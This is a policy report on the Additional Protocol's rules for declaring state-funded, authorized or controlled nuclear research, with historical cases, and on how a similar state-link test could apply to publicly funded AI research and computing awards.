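# Government-funded, authorized or controlled AI research as a category for treaty declarations

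## What the Additional Protocol asks states to declare about research

Treaties that restrict dangerous technologies often require governments to declare certain activities to an international body, so that inspectors can compare the declarations with what they find. Most of these declarations concern physical things, such as warheads, chemicals or uranium. The Additional Protocol, a nuclear inspection agreement whose model text dates from 1997, also requires states to declare some of their research, even where no nuclear material is present. Its firmest requirement covers relevant work if it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by" the state, or "carried out on behalf of" it. This report calls such work state-linked research, and uses "state-link test" for the question of whether a project qualifies. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could use the same test to decide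 which AI research governments would have to declare.

States submit their nuclear declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under a safeguards agreement, a state accounts to the IAEA for its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the accounts. The Additional Protocol adds to that agreement and cannot stand alone, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540.

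### Why material accounts miss research

Ordinary safeguards work much like bookkeeping. The IAEA sets up accounting zones, called material balance areas, to cover a state's nuclear plants. For each zone, the plant's operator records what comes in, what goes out and what a physical stocktaking finds. In its general guidance for states, the IAEA asks for separate accounts of uranium, thorium and plutonium, batch by batch. Inspectors can then look for missing material, but the accounts don't include a workshop that has never held any uranium.

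That matters because some steps towards a weapon do not need uranium or plutonium from the start. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) uses the gas centrifuge as its standard example. This fast-spinning cylinder enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, and engineers can take its design to an advanced level before putting any uranium in the machine. The same is true of pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Much of the difficult engineering may therefore be finished before any nuclear material appears in the accounts.

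This weakness became a political problem in 1991, when the IAEA's member states learned that safeguards in Iraq had failed to detect a secret weapons programme. The first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the work had gone on at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA spent the next five years rethinking the system. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) recounts that this led to a wider declaration, meant to show a state's nuclear potential as well as its stock of material.

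Research declarations are useful mainly in combination with other evidence, since a government could leave a project out. The IAEA compares them with what it learns about a state's purchases and with traces of nuclear material in environmental samples. A state that declares no enrichment research but keeps importing parts suited to centrifuges would face questions.

### The wording of the two duties

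Article 2.a.(i) of the model text requires a state to provide "a general description" of any "nuclear fuel cycle-related" research and development "not involving nuclear material", and to give its location. This applies wherever the work is carried out, provided the state has one of the four links to it already quoted.

A "general description" means a description of a programme or project. The IAEA wants to know what the work is, when it runs and what it is for, and expressly does not want technical detail. "Not involving nuclear material" avoids duplication, because states already report research that uses such material under their safeguards agreements. "Nuclear fuel cycle-related" has its own definition in Article 18.a, which covers work "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven things:

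- conversion, which changes nuclear material from one chemical form to another
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are small assemblies for experiments with chain reactions
- reprocessing, which recovers plutonium and uranium from used fuel
- the processing of certain highly radioactive wastes that contain plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), who reconstructed the negotiations in the second volume of the same review, reproduce an October 1996 draft that covered research "anywhere in" the declaring state. They describe the chairman's next revision as merely editorial and record no debate about the wording. The adopted text omits "in" and the blank for the state's name, leaving only "anywhere". This is a substantial change, because a government must now declare qualifying research that it pays for in another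 country.

The four links are broad. The IAEA reads them as covering any relevant research in which the state takes part, whether for its own purposes or for someone else's, and gives ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of involvement. An earlier draft had the words "owned, funded or authorized", and the negotiators replaced "owned" with references to control and to work on the state's behalf. The IAEA's guidelines bring ownership back, but only as an example. The negotiating record supports this broad reading. In January 1997 the committee's chairman agreed with the United Kingdom that the article covered all research "linked in any way to the state", in the summary by Rosenthal and colleagues.

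It is less clear when licensing brings research into this category. The treaty says "specifically authorized", while the guidelines say only "licensing", and these may not mean the same thing. A permit for one named project is a specific authorization on any reading, but a general business licence or a duty to follow factory safety rules seems not to be. During the negotiation, Germany argued that such general rules do not give a government enough authority to extract information about research, and the committee accepted the point. There is therefore a fair case for treating a project subject only to general regulation as private, although neither the treaty nor the guidelines specify how specific an authorization has to be.

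Research without any of the four links falls under Article 2.b.(i). Here the state "shall make every reasonable effort" to supply the same kind of information, and for a shorter list of subjects. The two duties form a first and a second tier:

| | First tier: Article 2.a.(i) | Second tier: Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose research | Work the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that others do on its behalf | Work with none of these links |
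| Where | Anywhere, including other countries | Inside the declaring state only |
| Subjects | All seven areas in Article 18.a | Enrichment, reprocessing, and processing of the listed wastes |
| Strength of the duty | The state must provide the declaration | The state must make every reasonable effort |
| Timing | Within 180 days of entry into force, then yearly | The same |
| Access for inspectors | On a question or inconsistency, with other means if the state cannot give access | The same |

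Because of this difference, if a private company designs a new reactor with its own money and without a specific authorization, neither tier covers the research, so long as no nuclear material is involved.

States accepted that gap to reach agreement. The IAEA's first draft had asked for all fuel cycle research "to the extent known to" the state. Germany objected in December 1995 that many bodies in industry and science planned, paid for and carried out nuclear research, and that most of this work needed no registration or licence. Japan added that governments could not usually get such information from companies, or vouch for it if they did. In the drafting committee, whose first meetings drew 61 states, Egypt and Slovakia then proposed deleting the requirement to report research without nuclear material. The United States and most other speakers opposed Germany's plan to move private research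 into a weaker article. The chairman's next draft moved it there, and nobody objected at the following meeting.

Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was too imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman kept the phrase, on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort. Rosenthal and colleagues read the record as meaning that a state may not use its own legislation as a ground for withholding information, and must pass whatever laws it needs to meet its reporting duties. Still, a government that asks a company and gets no answer can say that it tried, a defence it does not have under the first tier.

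These rules are already binding in many countries. The European Union's *Additional Protocol* (1999), signed in 1998 by 13 member states without nuclear weapons, the European Atomic Energy Community and the IAEA, has the same two tiers in almost the same words. Under it, the Community makes some of the declarations, but each member state declares its own research.

Declaring a project can also lead to a visit, though the IAEA is not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It may ask to see a declared research location to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. A state can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a bomb, provided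 the IAEA can still resolve the question or inconsistency.

### The exclusion for basic research

Article 18.a excludes several kinds of work from the definition, most importantly "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also excludes research on medical, agricultural, hydrological and industrial uses of radioisotopes, and work on health and environmental effects and on "improved maintenance".

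The IAEA proposes that a state should report a basic research project if successful results would have a direct application that relates, wholly or in part, to developing one of the seven listed processes or systems. For example, a state would report measurements of chemical reaction rates if the results are to go into a process for reprocessing used fuel. It would not report similar chemistry used to recover a radioisotope for hospitals, because that application doesn't relate to developing a listed process. The method of research makes no difference, and feasibility studies and computer simulations count if they address development of a listed process.

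The test depends heavily on purpose. The guidelines describe basic research as work that aims to add to scientific knowledge and that nobody is currently pursuing for an application, though it may well lead to one later. Outsiders can observe reaction rates more easily than motives, so a state that wanted to leave a project out of its declaration could describe it as curiosity-driven. The IAEA acknowledges that no guidance can cover every case and encourages governments to consult it about doubtful ones.

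Safety research was also hard to classify, because the treaty excludes studies of health effects but not safety research, and the two overlap. The agency considers work on preventing accidental chain reactions, or on cooling a reactor after it loses its coolant, to be part of developing the process itself, so states should report it. They do not need to report studies of the long-term effects of low radiation doses.

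### One declaration, step by step

The guidelines contain sample forms for an imaginary country, Ruritania, whose protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. Its first research declaration is due 180 days later, on 27 October. The form has columns for the fuel cycle stage, the location and a general description.

One of Ruritania's entries concerns software. Engineers at the University of Ruritania are writing a simulation package that calculates how fuel burns up in several types of reactor core. The entry gives:

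- the title of the project and its number, UR/GCSP/01, so that later correspondence can refer to it without confusion
- the state's connection, which is that the Ministry of Science and Industry sponsors the work together with a group of private utilities
- the objective, an improved code that will help operators get more energy from their fuel without losing safety margins
- the location, down to the department, building and street address
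- the expected end date, 30 June 2003

Under the guidelines, the state should also report the project's stage, its intended application if the objectives leave that unclear, and any collaborating foreign organisations. If several organisations or sites share a project, each gets its own entry. The state may mark places where it would want managed access.

The state then updates its declaration by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. Ruritania reports that the software team found some of its physics data too poor, that the sponsors have approved a separate study to look for better data, and that the main project will now run until 2006. When a project stops, the state reports it one last time. If an update doesn't mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry still holds.

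The neighbouring entries show how the state-link test sorts mixed cases. A privately sponsored study of laser enrichment goes in the first tier because a government laboratory carries it out. Ruritania also declares in that tier its part in a waste management study in another country, Uratopia, although the study has so far reached only a literature review and initial planning. A private firm's work on lasers for uranium enrichment goes in the second tier. The university's government-sponsored projects go in the first tier and its own reprocessing design study in the second, because the tier depends on the project and its links to the state rather than on the kind of institution.

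Under Article 2.a.(x), a state must also declare general plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once the relevant authorities have approved them. Under Article 2.c, it must expand on or clarify anything it has declared if the IAEA asks.

The protocol is legally binding, but the guidelines are only advice. The IAEA issued the first version of the guidelines in August 1997. That version did little more than repeat the treaty's language on research, and the agency revised it after consulting states from 2002 to 2003. The 2004 edition seems to be the latest, since the agency's catalogue page shows no later one, although the IAEA's *Guidance Documents* list includes newer general guides, one of them on providing information. The IAEA's *Protocol Reporter 3* (2022) is a short course on software that states can now use to prepare their declarations, including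 those on research.

### The AI side of the comparison

The comparison with AI uses three terms. A training run is the process that produces an AI model. The developer feeds the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Compute is the processing power this takes, often counted in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, would deliver about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Frontier AI research is work that advances or trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and it includes training runs of this size and larger.

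Algorithmic research is the search for better methods, such as a new model design, a better choice of data or a more efficient training procedure. Researchers usually try ideas in many small runs and scale up the few that work. Better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, or equally capable models with less.

People who design rules for AI have focused mostly on compute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that several proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material. The comparison is appealing because chips are physical objects that a treaty body could count.

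But a limit on compute has the same weakness as uranium accounting. Suppose a treaty applies to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model to a quarter. A developer could then use 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model that would earlier have reached the threshold, and the treaty would not cover it even though the developer has hidden no chips. A treaty body that knew only about chips would learn of the change late, much as the IAEA could once have learned of a mature centrifuge design only when uranium arrived.

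The parallel with AI is imperfect. A nuclear engineer can work for years without nuclear material, so the treaty can define a category of research by the absence of that material. Almost all AI research uses some chips, so drafters would have to pick an amount of compute below which a project counts only as research. They would also need an equivalent of Article 18.a that lists the relevant kinds of AI work, and they would have to decide what counts as basic research in a field where a general finding about training can quickly become a product improvement.

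Declarations about AI research would also be harder to check. Hatz collects critics' objections to the nuclear analogy, including that AI is digital and difficult to detect, and that non-state actors do much of the research. An IAEA inspector can swab a bench for uranium particles, but a new training method may exist only as a few pages of text and code. A treaty body would therefore depend more on what governments already know about the research, and they are likely to know most about work they fund, run or have to approve.

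## How the state-link test has worked for nuclear research

Outsiders know little about how governments apply the state-link test, because the IAEA keeps their declarations confidential. The best evidence comes from the worked examples in the agency's guidelines and from one real declaration, which the United States published more or less by accident in 2009. Three known cases of enrichment research, two of them secret at the time, also help show what the test could have caught.

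### Hard cases in the guidelines

The IAEA concedes in its guidelines that the two tiers are sometimes difficult to tell apart. Two of the entries for the invented state of Ruritania show how broad the first tier is.

One example is the privately funded study of laser enrichment at the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory. The entry mentions no permit or government client, so the laboratory is the study's only connection to the state. Of the treaty's four links, control fits best, because whoever runs a laboratory decides who works there and what they work on.

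The study has two phases, each with its own entry. In the first, researchers examine whether two commercially available lasers could enrich uranium. In the second, they estimate the cost of enrichment and design laboratory-scale test equipment. Scientists at the University of Ruritania originally developed the method to separate stable isotopes, which are not radioactive. That earlier work falls outside the seven areas in Article 18.a, so Ruritania would have had to declare only the research into whether the method works on uranium.

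The entry also refers the reader to Ruritania's separate description of its nuclear sites, which includes two facts missing from the research entry: the laser project shares a building with a centrifuge workshop, and the Advanced Projects Agency leases about a third of the space. Private tenants cannot use a building's ownership to stay off such a description, because the guidelines make ownership irrelevant to a site's boundary. Ruritania leaves out three old buildings that it has sold to private firms. It attaches a note explaining why and adds that the new owners would meet the IAEA although their work is highly proprietary.

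The other hard case is the university's reactor simulation code, which a ministry sponsors together with a group of private utilities. The entry doesn't include the ministry's share of the cost, and neither the treaty nor the guidelines set a minimum, so the project appears to fall into the first tier whether the ministry pays 5% or 95%.

That makes the test easy to apply, because nobody has to examine the budget. It also lets sponsors avoid the test by putting public money into one project and private money into a closely related one.

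### The American declaration of 2009

The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998, and it entered into force on 6 January 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' post *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017). The first declaration was due on 5 July, the date on its forms. President Obama sent Congress a draft on 5 May, with a covering message that the White House (2009) released the same day. The full draft is in House Document 111-37, *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities* (U.S. Government Printing Office, 2009).

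The declaration covers only civilian work because the American protocol has a national-security exclusion. In his message, Obama certified that every department with a national security interest had examined each entry. The document therefore shows how officials sorted the research they were willing to declare, but does not indicate what they held back.

The entries are split very unevenly between the two tiers. The first tier has 128 entries over 148 pages. The second has two on a single page, one for the reactor builder Westinghouse and one for a corporate research centre. Some projects have several entries, and at least six of the 128 concern the same Westinghouse reactor, but the second tier is still nearly empty by comparison.

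There are several possible reasons. The second tier covers only three subjects, so most private reactor research falls outside it. Much of the American nuclear industry's research also received federal money, which moves it to the first tier. Some companies may not have reported everything. The declaration cannot show how much each reason contributed.

Roughly the first 20 entries in the first tier come from industry. More than 100 of the rest describe work at national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), the ministry that runs most American nuclear research. Universities appear mainly as partners. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, was developing a ceramic fuel with the State University of New York at Stony Brook. The universities' limited role is a little surprising, since the DOE also pays for university research, which the word "funded" would cover. Officials may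 have regarded most of those grants as basic research, although the document contains no explanation.

#### Paid for by the state, or only done on its premises

The national laboratories' entries describe the state's connection to each project in a field headed "State Relationship", which normally has one of two answers. Most often it reads "Funded by DOE and performed on a DOE location". In a sizeable minority of entries it reads only "Performed on a DOE location". The second answer covers a mixed group of projects:

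| Project | "State Relationship" | Who was behind the work |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne's research on separating used fuel | Funded by DOE and performed on a DOE location | The DOE |
| Argonne's tests on cooling a molten reactor core with water | Performed on a DOE location | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the French utility Electricité de France |
| Oak Ridge's reactor analysis tools | Performed on a DOE location | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator |
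| Idaho's work on refining nuclear fuel | Performed on a DOE location | Apparently the laboratory's own discretionary research fund |
| Los Alamos's assessment of a small reactor called Hyperion | Performed on a DOE location | The entry names no sponsor, but a private company was promoting the design |

The shorter answer seems to mean only that the work did not come from one of the DOE's own programmes. The money was not necessarily private. The Argonne tests are the closest real match to Ruritania's laser study, since foreign sponsors paid and a government laboratory did the work. American officials put the tests in the first tier, as the guidelines advise.

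Some of the projects with the shorter answer consisted entirely of computing. At Oak Ridge, researchers were writing a program to model how power spreads through a reactor core, designed to use the full capacity of the laboratory's largest computers. The entry gives no connection to the state besides the laboratory. American officials were thus willing to declare a software project because of where it was done, a precedent relevant to AI research on public supercomputers.

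#### How a commercial reactor came to be on the list

The AP1000 is a reactor that Westinghouse designed to sell to electricity companies. Several first-tier entries cover the final stage of its design, including its control systems, from 29 June 2007 to 30 November 2011. One has the project number DE-FC07-07ID14779. Elsewhere in the declaration, a number beginning with the same letters belongs to a cooperative agreement ("Coop Agreement"), under which a federal agency helps pay for a project and takes some part in it. So the AP1000 work probably qualified because the DOE helped pay for it.

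A reactor design that a company pays for itself can fall outside both tiers. So unless American officials regarded the safety regulator's approval as a specific authorization, Westinghouse's decision to accept public money determined whether the IAEA learned about the final design of a major new reactor.

#### What else the officials put in

Overall, the declarations seem to include too much rather than too little. One entry describes training for nuclear regulators from Armenia, Russia and Ukraine, which is not really research. Another covers a long-running programme to convert research reactors so that they no longer need highly enriched uranium. It lists each partner country separately, and reports no involvement in 2008 for the Netherlands and Turkey.

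The United States also took "anywhere" to include research abroad. Under one programme, Argonne's staff wrote contracts for former Soviet weapons scientists, who did the research in their own laboratories at home. The United States declared this research even though its role was only to define the work, review the reports and approve payment.

The exclusion for basic research had less effect than one might expect. Los Alamos declared a project on the chemistry of some radioactive elements in alkaline conditions because the results were intended for use in separating used fuel. Another project was to produce data on how neutrons interact with atoms. Its entry describes these data as basic science and notes that anyone can get them from public data centres, but they were also meant for designing new fuel cycles. In both cases, officials followed the IAEA's advice to consider how the research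 would be used.

Each laboratory entry has an objective, an application and a percentage of completion, but the descriptions often lack detail. The full description of the work at Los Alamos on one reactor fuel is "Nuclear fuel modeling". An inspector could not learn from this whether the project was going well, or even what was new about it.

Readers learn more from the declaration when they combine its entries. The United States also had to submit ten-year plans, one of which concerns new ways of separating used fuel. That plan names seven national laboratories, refers back to at least 17 first-tier entries and says the methods could be used in the 2020s. It shows that these short entries, scattered through 148 pages, belong to a single programme with a goal and a timetable.

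The information was eight months old by the deadline. The forms describe the position on 3 November 2008, two months before the protocol entered into force, although the guidelines suggest a date after entry into force. One Westinghouse study, on temperatures in a reactor pipe, was to run from September 2008 to January 2009, so it should have ended five months before the deadline. This did little harm because reactor projects take years. But an AI project can start and finish between two yearly reports, so a treaty on AI research would need shorter intervals.

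Obama sent Congress a list of additions and deletions in March 2010, according to the White House's *Letter from the President to Congress Concerning Declarations to the IAEA* (2010), so the yearly update was under way by then.

#### Publication, and the lack of assessments

Outsiders can study all this only because of confusion over how the list was marked. Ogden (2009), the printing office's inspector general, found in *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites* that nearly every page had the marking "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". That is an IAEA label, and the American government regarded the list as sensitive but unclassified. A clerk at the House of Representatives noticed the marking and asked several offices, including the IAEA and the White House, what to do. She was told that an unclassified document should go to the printer.

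The printing office produced more than 800 copies and put the list online within a day. The list stayed online until 2 June, when a lawyer at the Department of Commerce pointed to a sentence in Obama's message that exempted the information from public disclosure. By then at least 265 copies had gone to Congress and federal agencies. Ogden found no wrongdoing by the printing office.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then assessed the harm and reported, in a passage that IPFM quotes, that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. It relied on the opinions of officials at the DOE, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose agencies had vetted the list beforehand. The officials had an interest in saying so, but their view is plausible because entries as brief as "Nuclear fuel modeling" reveal little.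 The finding concerned national security, and a company worried about its competitors might have judged the release differently. AI developers would probably raise the same worry about a treaty body.

IPFM has urged other governments to let the IAEA publish their lists, along with its detailed yearly findings. Without those, nobody outside the system can compare two countries' declarations or calculate what share of the relevant research they cover. There seems to be no published assessment of how complete research declarations are. Anyone who proposes the same duty for AI therefore has almost no public evidence of how well it has worked, despite its long use.

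### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea is the best-known case of the protocol helping to reveal hidden research. Its protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, so its first declarations were due in mid-August. On 23 August the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state body, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it.

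The scientists had used atomic vapour laser isotope separation. The operator heats uranium metal until it gives off vapour, then tunes lasers to strip electrons only from uranium-235 atoms. Electrically charged plates collect the uranium-235.

The IAEA's Director General reported to the Board of Governors in November 2004 that the institute had made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in at least three experiments. The average enrichment was 10.2%, and the highest was 77%. That average implies about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for the amount needed for a bomb. The uranium metal came from a stock that South Korea had produced in the 1980s and never declared.

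The government said that a small group of scientists had acted on their own initiative, and that officials had learned of the experiments only while preparing the declarations. The Board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing. It did not refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.

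This is fairly good evidence for one benefit of the first tier. A government that has to sign a list of its institutes' research must first ask them what they have been doing, and it has the authority to insist on an answer. If the official account is right, this is how the South Korean government learned what its own scientists had done.

The case is weaker evidence about detection. The experiments involved uranium, so the ordinary safeguards agreement already required South Korea to report them in 2000, but it did not do so for four years. The research duty concerns current work, so it may not have required South Korea to disclose experiments that were long over by 2004. The government chose to disclose them, perhaps partly because it expected inspectors to visit the institute under their new rights and find traces. Before the protocol took effect, the IAEA had reportedly asked to see the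 laser laboratories, and South Korea had refused. A government that had ordered the experiments itself could have kept quiet and hoped that inspectors would not find out.

### Kalaye Electric

Iran's case comes closer to deliberate concealment. Kalaye Electric was nominally an ordinary company with a workshop in Tehran, but it worked for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. From the late 1990s until 2002, the workshop was the centre of Iran's gas centrifuge research.

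Kalaye's status as a company would not have put its research outside the state-link test. Kalaye did the research on the state's behalf and almost certainly under its control, and either link is enough. The drafters' decision to replace "owned" looks sensible here, since it makes the workshop's legal status irrelevant.

The state-link test did not apply to Iran's early centrifuge research. Iran signed an Additional Protocol only in December 2003, followed it voluntarily until early 2006 and never ratified it. Before signing, it had no duty to declare centrifuge research that did not use nuclear material. It did breach its obligations by testing centrifuges with uranium gas and not reporting the tests.

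The IAEA established this by other means. An Iranian opposition group drew attention to the workshop in early 2003, and the agency asked to go in and take samples. Iran first said the company had made centrifuge parts but not tested them with uranium. Iran did not allow sampling until August, and by then workers had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted to tests in 1999 and 2002.

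A declaration duty would have given the IAEA an earlier and clearer ground for complaint, because omitting the whole centrifuge programme would have been a breach even before any uranium arrived. But the duty alone would not have revealed the workshop, since finding it took an informant and physical traces that survived a renovation. An AI treaty could count on informants, but probably not on such traces.

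### Silex, a private laser project

Both cases involved a state body or a company acting for one. Silex Systems, by contrast, was a private firm that worked more or less openly. It developed a laser enrichment process in Australia in the 1990s, sold rights to an American enrichment company in 1996 and listed its shares on the Australian stock exchange in 1998. Its laboratory was on the campus of the Australian government's nuclear research agency.

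It is not obvious which tier Silex's research belongs in. Silex did the research itself, unlike the sponsors of Ruritania's laser study, and was only a neighbour of the government's scientists, which suggests the second tier. But Australian law requires a permit to hold enrichment technology, and a permit for one firm's specific process looks like a specific authorization, which suggests the first. Australia has not published its declarations, so the answer is not public.

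The choice has little effect here on whether the IAEA learns of the research, because enrichment is one of the three subjects the second tier covers. The Australian government also knew the project well and negotiated an agreement with the United States on sharing the technology. In 2001 the American government classified parts of the technology, although a private foreign company had invented them. Silex shows that a state can keep track of private research when a law already requires the firm to disclose it, but not how the second tier would work with a firm that wanted to conceal its research.

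One first-tier entry in the American declaration, "Laser Enrichment Test Loop", describes work on enriching uranium with lasers that began in October 2006. General Electric had acquired the rights to the Silex process that year, so this was probably the same technology. If it was, American officials put a private company's enrichment research in the first tier, perhaps because the safety regulator had to license the equipment. The licence would then have been the link to the state, as public funding was for the AP1000.

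## AI research paid for with public money or public computing time

Funding should be the easiest of the four links to establish for AI research, because payments leave records. But governments support AI research in many ways, and only some resemble grants. The Additional Protocol doesn't define "funded", so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which kinds of support count.

### Six kinds of public support

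| Form | What the state does | Does it fund research? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for a project that researchers have proposed | Yes |
| Cooperative agreement | Pays for a project and takes some part in it | Yes |
| Public computing allocation | Gives a project time on a computer, often with no cash | Yes, in effect |
| Compute voucher | Pays part of a firm's bill from a commercial computing provider | Usually, if the firm uses it to develop models |
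| Tax credit | Cuts the tax of any firm that spends money on research | Probably not |
| Ordinary purchase | Pays for a product that already exists | No |

The first two are simple, except that a public body can also pay for services that support research. For example, the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run an operations centre for American AI researchers under a five-year, $35 million cooperative award (SDSC, 2026). Running such a service is not AI research, though many of the projects that use it are.

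Computing time should count as funding because researchers would otherwise have to buy it. British rules already treat it that way. The *AI open access call* (2026), which offers time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, gives successful applicants no money but applies subsidy law to the time itself. Compute may make up at most 70% of a small firm's eligible costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, so officials already put a money value on the award.

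Vouchers work similarly, except that a private company owns the computers. In July 2025, Shanghai's city government announced 600 million yuan in vouchers. A treaty would need to make clear that money from cities and provinces counts as state money.

Tax credits are harder to exclude. A credit costs the treasury as much as a grant of the same size, so an economist might call both funding. But officials choose which projects receive grants, whereas a company claims a credit for research it has chosen itself. Most American AI developers with researchers in the United States can probably claim the federal research credit, so counting credits would put nearly the whole industry in the first tier. Drafters who want that result should say so explicitly in the treaty. The claim that governments know nothing about the research is a weaker reason to exclude credits. Since August 2023, for instance,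 British companies have had to describe their projects to the tax authority when they claim relief.

Buying a finished product differs from funding research because the state pays to use something the developer has already made. If a ministry subscribes to a chatbot, some of its payment may help fund the next model, as any other customer's might, but the ministry has no say in the research. If such purchases counted as public funding, one government subscription could make a company's entire research programme state-linked.

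Research required by a contract counts as government-funded, whatever the contract is called, because the company is working on the state's behalf. American rules let contractors charge some of the research they choose themselves to government contracts as overhead, an intermediate case that resembles a tax credit more than a grant.

### How computing allocations work

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many public schemes measure their awards in GPU hours, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. The main American scheme for universities is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, has since supported more than 800 research projects through it and is now making it permanent.

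*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application procedure. A team in the United States submits a proposal of under three pages, including any other funding for the work. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee with members from every computing provider matches the successful projects to machines. The research must have an AI component, and the team must use its computing time within 12 months and make its results openly available. NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name and details of the award.

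Some of NAIRR's computers belong to companies. The cloud provider Voltage Park promised one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to NSF, and Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). A project that used only donated time would cost the government little more than the price of reviewing it. Whether the state has funded such a project is arguable, but a public programme did select it. The simplest rule would count every award made through a public programme, no matter who owns the chips.

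The Department of Energy allocates time on its own supercomputers. Its INCITE programme distributes 60% of the time on the largest machines and chose 75 of 143 proposals for 2026, according to OLCF (2026), the computing centre at Oak Ridge. A second programme, ALCC, awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in July 2025, an average of about 680,000 each (Department of Energy, 2025). A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and each has four GPUs on Frontier and six on Aurora.

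Much of this computing time goes to science that has little to do with AI. For example, INCITE (2026) lists a 35-trillion-particle simulation of the universe, which gets 510,000 node-hours on Aurora. A treaty that counted large computing awards regardless of purpose would include a lot of research unrelated to AI, such as astronomy.

INCITE also accepts applicants from any country, so some projects could be declared twice. One project, led from Sorbonne University with the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals, has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to help train a chemistry model for drug discovery. The United States supplies the computer, and France probably pays some of the researchers. If the project qualified as AI research, both countries might have to declare it. The duplication would be a small nuisance for them, but it would help a treaty body, which could compare the two entries.

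The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. It oversees 19 "AI Factories", which combine computers with technical help (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Small firms can request up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months and get approval within four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Larger projects can have access for up to a year (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*). Users pay nothing but must submit a final report. A treaty body could also use these reports to learn about projects that start and end between two yearly declarations.

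The operators of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, give small AI firms free computing time for innovation and charge other industrial users for what they use. The state would therefore be funding a start-up's project that used free time but not a bank's project that paid for access, even if both ran on the same chips. Whether a public owner also "controls" what happens on its computers is a separate question.

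Another gap is that some European funding comes from the European Union, which is not a state, while the protocol's model text covers funding by the state that signs. An AI treaty would need to specify who declares a Greek start-up's work on a computer in Finland that several governments and the Union bought together. The country where the researchers work seems the best choice, since its officials can most easily ask them questions.

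Some Asian governments give larger awards to fewer companies. South Korea is running a contest to build national AI models. In August 2026 it advanced three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, to the next stage and promised each about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, Edaily reported. Leasing the chips costs about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, and Choi Dong-won, a science ministry official, said this assumes six months' use. India's government announced in April 2025 that the start-up Sarvam AI would get about 4,000 H100 chips for six months to train a national model.

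DigitalToday reports that South Korea's ministry also plans to review how recipients use its chips every month in a related programme, and to take chips back if a project uses them for another purpose. A government that does this could report much more often than once a year.

### Award sizes beside a frontier training run

The example training run given earlier used about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and took 21.6 million GPU hours. The table compares public awards with that run, assuming that every chip works at 40% of its top speed. The top speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for an H100, 2.3 times that for a B200 and 0.4 times that for Frontier's older chips.

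| Award | Size | Approximate FLOP | Share of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.05% |
| Europe, Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.2% |
| UK, largest open-access award | 1.4 million GPU hours | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6% |
| US, large INCITE award | 1 million node-hours on Frontier | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7% |
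| South Korea, one national team | 1,000 B200 chips for six months | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 45% |
| India, Sarvam AI | 4,000 H100 chips for six months | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 80% |

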